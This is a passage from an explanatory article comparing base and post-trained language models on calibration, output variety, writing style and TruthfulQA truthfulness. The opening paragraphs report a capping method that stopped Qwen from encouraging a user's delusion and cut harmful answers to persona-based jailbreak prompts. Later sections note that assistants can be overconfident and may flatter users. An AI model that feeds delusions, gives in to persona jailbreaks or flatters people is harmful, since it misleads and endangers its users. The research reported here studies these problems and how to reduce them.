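Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 8 where it is. Capping therefore leaves ordinary replies mostly unchanged, unlike a constant push.

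With capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the limit partly based on how well they worked on these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones. They tried it on only two older models that did not reason before answering, and they used simulated users in the longer conversations.

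## How base models differ from assistants in confidence, variety and truthfulness

Post-training usually makes a model far too sure of its answers and its writing less varied, but it tends to make the model repeat fewer popular falsehoods. Direct comparisons require the weights of both the base model and the assistant, so most use open models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, which are now old.

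### Confidence before and after post-training

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which can serve as a measure of its confidence. The model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions. On 50 of them it gives its answer a probability of 60% and gets 30 right, so here it is calibrated. On the other 50 it gives its answer 90% and again gets 30 right, so here it is overconfident by 30 points. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

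ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Each b is a group of questions with similar confidence, n_b is the number of questions in it, and n is the total. In the example, the error is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. On a subset of MMLU, the GPT-4 base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so better performance doesn't explain the tuned model's extra confidence. The report doesn't describe the training in enough detail to show which part caused the change.

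Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found the same change in open models. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
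| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the calibration error grew at least fivefold in all seven models tested on these questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%. This fits the finding that post-training gives a model's first answer a much larger lead over the alternatives. A model can also be well calibrated without knowing much. The smallest Gemma base model does barely better than guessing, but its confidence is suitably low.

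Probabilities of single letters don't help with open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 such tests on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave base and instruct models the same kind of prompt, with five worked examples.

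Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, typically by being overconfident.

### Why next-token training keeps confidence in check

The explanation lies in what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that on a certain type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model gives A a probability of q. In next-token training, its average loss is

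L = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model does best by being calibrated. Suppose training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always answering A, although it will still be wrong 40% of the time. A KL penalty would keep q somewhat below 1.

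Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should produce a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, because fixing poor calibration is an easy way to reduce the loss. They expect this provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so it need not harm calibration much. They tested three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO clearly was not.

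Good calibration also depends on the model being able to predict its answer in advance. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common final answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but many of the sampled solutions reached a different answer. A model can't easily predict its answer before it has done the reasoning, so good calibration in quick answers may not carry over to the hard problems that people now use models to reason through.

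### Mixing the two sets of weights

If the base model is calibrated and the instruct model follows instructions, one could try averaging them. Hu and colleagues did this with the weights themselves:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_instruct

Here θ stands for all the numbers in the model, and λ is the share taken from the instruct version. Their main results use a variant that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, but the simple average behaves similarly. It needs no further training. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

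| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Safety score (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

With λ = 0.4, the merged model is more accurate than either parent and much better calibrated than the instruct version. Hu and colleagues call such mixtures "sweet spots", but this one follows exact instructions only about half as often as the instruct model. A mixture with λ = 0.9 keeps nearly all of the instruction-following but recovers only a fifth of the lost calibration. The trade-off was better for Llama-3.1-8B, where λ = 0.9 cut calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with the same accuracy.

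The loss of safety is harder to accept. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, a mixture with only a tenth of the base model lost about two thirds of the improvement from post-training. Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, since every mixture scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. The differences are small, and a developer of a public chatbot would care more about the drop from the instruct model.

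Merging also requires both sets of weights, so customers of a commercial service can't do it. A simpler remedy, temperature scaling, flattens the probabilities by a constant factor. It can lower the calibration error, but it doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so it can't improve accuracy. It also needs labelled questions to set the factor. *EpiCaR* (2026) instead tries to build calibration into training, and compares this approach with merging.

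### Random numbers, games and poems

Overconfidence is most harmful when no single answer is right. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, though 7 was slightly more common. Four tuned versions gave 7 more often than the base models did, and Meta's own instruct model answered 7 most of the time. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models mostly avoided repeats. People also avoid repeats when they try to look random, but a truly random sequence of ten usually contains several.

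A predictable player also loses games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors, and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places, against a program that could see the probabilities of the model's next move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 70 billion parameters:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
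| Perfectly random | 0 | +71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after example replies | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference pairs | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 as released | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Picking random numbers is not a practical use for a language model, and the opponent in this test is unusually well informed. The order of the rows is still informative, because the same base model became more predictable after training on example replies, and even more predictable after preference training. However, West and Potts formatted each prompt as the model expected, so the chat template may account for some of the gap between the base model and the tuned models.

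They also held small poetry contests on four topics, with five four-line poems from each of three models. Human judges chose a base-model poem as the most original in all four contests. The base model's winning coffee poem has adenosine dancing through the writer's receptors, while the tuned models wrote about rich aromas and soothing friends. The judges never chose a base-model poem as the most pleasant, and they preferred one overall only once. Across all the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). With so few poems, this is weak evidence about poetry, but it suggests how a reward based on preferences could make a model's writing more agreeable and less varied.

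### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss to raters who like familiar text. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log p₀(y | x)

The first term is how good reply y really is. The second is higher for replies that the base model finds probable, and α is how much raters care about that. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of preference training gives

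p(y | x) = p₀(y | x)^γ · e^( r_true(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), with γ = 1 + α / β

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which makes common replies even more common. Suppose a base model produces four equally good jokes about coffee 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and the trained model produces the first joke 84% of the time and the last about once in 5,000 replies. Because the jokes are equally good, this shift comes entirely from the raters' slight preference for the familiar.

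To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct and checked whether the raters scored the more typical reply as more helpful. Raters tended to do so, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in a formula about whole replies. They are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is.

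The bias also can't explain all of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how different a model's poems were from each other at each stage of Tülu 3. The score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example replies, and then to 10.8% after preference training, so most of the variety was gone before preference training began. The example replies may have passed on the bias if preference-trained models wrote them, but training on a narrow set of polished answers could also reduce variety without the bias. In the Mistral models, calibration declined much less under the same kind of training, so confidence about facts and variety in writing needn't decline together.

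A tuned model can still produce much of a base model's variety. One model, asked repeatedly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for five stories with a probability for each, the results included one about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia and one about the last star in the universe going out. With this kind of prompt, the variety of Tülu 3's poems stayed at around 30% through all the later stages of training.

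Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list of five, and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the list. The probabilities helped more with poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as or worse than a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the method's coverage was slightly higher for a small Llama model (93.8% against 92.4%) and lower for GPT-4o (87.2% against 92.8%).

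More variety doesn't necessarily make a model more like people. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in human groups, the Gemma base model scored 7.7 and the instruct model scored 18.2. The best mixture of the two scored 20.4, according to Hu and colleagues.

### Continuing a human text in its own style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested whether models can keep to a style that someone else has set. They gave each model the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compared its continuation with the real one. The comparison used six dimensions from linguistics, such as how narrative a text is, each computed from grammatical features like past-tense verbs and pronouns. The score for a dimension is

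b = average difference between the real and the generated continuation / standard error of the difference between the two halves of the real texts

The division is needed because human authors also change style partway through a text.

The largest Llama 3.1 base model came closest to the human texts overall, and davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also came very close. Most models differed from the human texts in the same ways. Their writing was more informational, less personally involved, and more explicit about what it referred to. When continuing a memoir about hope, GPT-4.5 used many adjectives, while Llama stayed close to the original. Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 had no systematic effect, so these differences don't come only from choosing likely words too often.

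The system prompt also had a large effect on style. When GPT-3.5 was given ChatGPT's long system prompt instead of a brief request to continue the text, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own under the brief request. Some of what people recognise as an assistant's prose may therefore come from the system prompt.

The base models' advantage did not extend to Czech. Llama and davinci-002 couldn't produce usable Czech texts, and the best result came from an assistant, Claude 3 Opus, which still deviated from human style about as much as the worst models did in English. The task, continuing a document, is also what base models learn to do, whereas the instruct models tended to summarise or answer the text until the researchers told them to continue it.

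### What TruthfulQA scores measure

TruthfulQA's 817 questions target popular misconceptions, and among early base models, the largest were the most likely to repeat them. The best performer in the original tests was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

Even the 58% overstates how often GPT-3 answered correctly, because Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but hardly affected how often it gave true and informative answers. A model can therefore improve its truthfulness score a good deal by learning when not to answer, which is useful in an assistant but doesn't mean the model knows more.

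Post-training has generally raised these scores. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the tuned version did much better. For example, the tuned version answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, although it still missed a question about a guitarist named Elvis who wasn't Presley. OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may have come from training on the answers.

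*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives more recent scores of 61.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An earlier paper reported 32.5% for Alpaca, a lightly tuned Llama model from 2023. The two papers used different judges and procedures, so the gap between their figures is unreliable. Reasoning before answering added 12 points on a sample of 200 questions, so how one asks can matter about as much as the choice between two models.

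How much post-training improves truthfulness depends on what it rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning for truthfulness to small Llama and Qwen instruct models and compared it with other methods, including ordinary training on human feedback. The models trained with the truthfulness reward made up the fewest answers. The difference was clearest on questions that almost no method could answer correctly, where the other models mostly made up an answer.

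### Whether the base model is the honest version

A base model's probabilities are a better guide to what it knows than an assistant's, and it gives up a correct answer less readily when a user merely objects. This doesn't necessarily mean that post-training covers up a more honest model, because the text a base model writes often doesn't show its uncertainty. A calibrated base model that assigns a 40% probability to a wrong answer will write that answer in about four out of ten replies, often with no sign of doubt. Someone who reads only one reply can't tell how uncertain the model was.

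Good calibration on ordinary questions also doesn't guarantee good calibration on misconceptions. Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a model's confidence can match its accuracy on trivia even if it gives far too much probability to a popular myth. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration for questions like those in the training data, and people often state the myth as fact in that data.

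A base model's answers change with the prompt, so it is also unclear which would count as its honest answer. Researchers can learn something about a model's uncertainty from the base model's probabilities, and might use them to check an overconfident assistant. A person who wants true statements is usually better off with the assistant, even though it may sound overconfident and may flatter them.

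### Getting a base model to take the test

A base model often needs examples to answer in the required form, and a poor score can mean only that the prompt didn't make the task clear. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave the base version of Ministral 3 14B 2.5% of the possible points and the instruct version 34.9%. The two versions had different prompts and output limits, so the scores don't show how much of this gap reflects ability.

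Five correct answers in the prompt show the model the format, but they also suggest that the document is one in which people answer correctly. Lin and colleagues advise against putting TruthfulQA examples in the prompt because they suspect this would make a model look more truthful than it is in real use. Their standard prompt uses unrelated trivia questions instead. No choice of prompt is neutral, because it always affects which character the base model will continue. Giving both versions of a model the same examples, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, at least makes the comparison even.

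Scores can also be incomparable because the tasks differ. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama base models score about 60% on TruthfulQA without examples, almost the same as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the base models were classifying answers, and could have got many right by guessing, while the instruct model was writing its own answers.

### Base models that have read assistants' replies

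Even a base model whose developer added no instruction data may have learned from assistants' replies, because many have been posted on the web since ChatGPT came out. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which scientists value because it was made before atomic tests contaminated later metal. They could not rule out that the Llama and Mistral base models had been trained on assistants' replies.

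One way to look for assistants' replies in a model's training data is to let the model write without a prompt. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024) found that the most likely text from the Llama 3 8B base model was a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer. Phi-3, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic text, produced what looked like part of a coding request with a ChatGPT-style reply. But a single output is only weak evidence of how much of the training data was like it, and the arithmetic question points to test-like material more than to assistants' replies.

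Test questions can leak into pretraining too. *Unsupervised Elicitation* notes that Qwen base models improve on benchmarks even when researchers train them on random rewards, and attributes this to leaked data. Llama models did not show the same effect.

Assistants' replies in pretraining data make a base model resemble its instruct version, so studies tend to underestimate how much assistant training changes a model. Leaked test answers can raise both versions' scores and hide a difference in how they would do on new questions. Using davinci-002 avoids much of this contamination, but it is an old model, and any difference from a current assistant could come from size or data rather than assistant training. An early checkpoint such as Arcee AI's avoids the added instruction data, but not necessarily the assistants' replies that people posted online. With Olmo 3, researchers can at least search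 the pretraining data for such replies and compare checkpoints from before and after the developers added instruction data.
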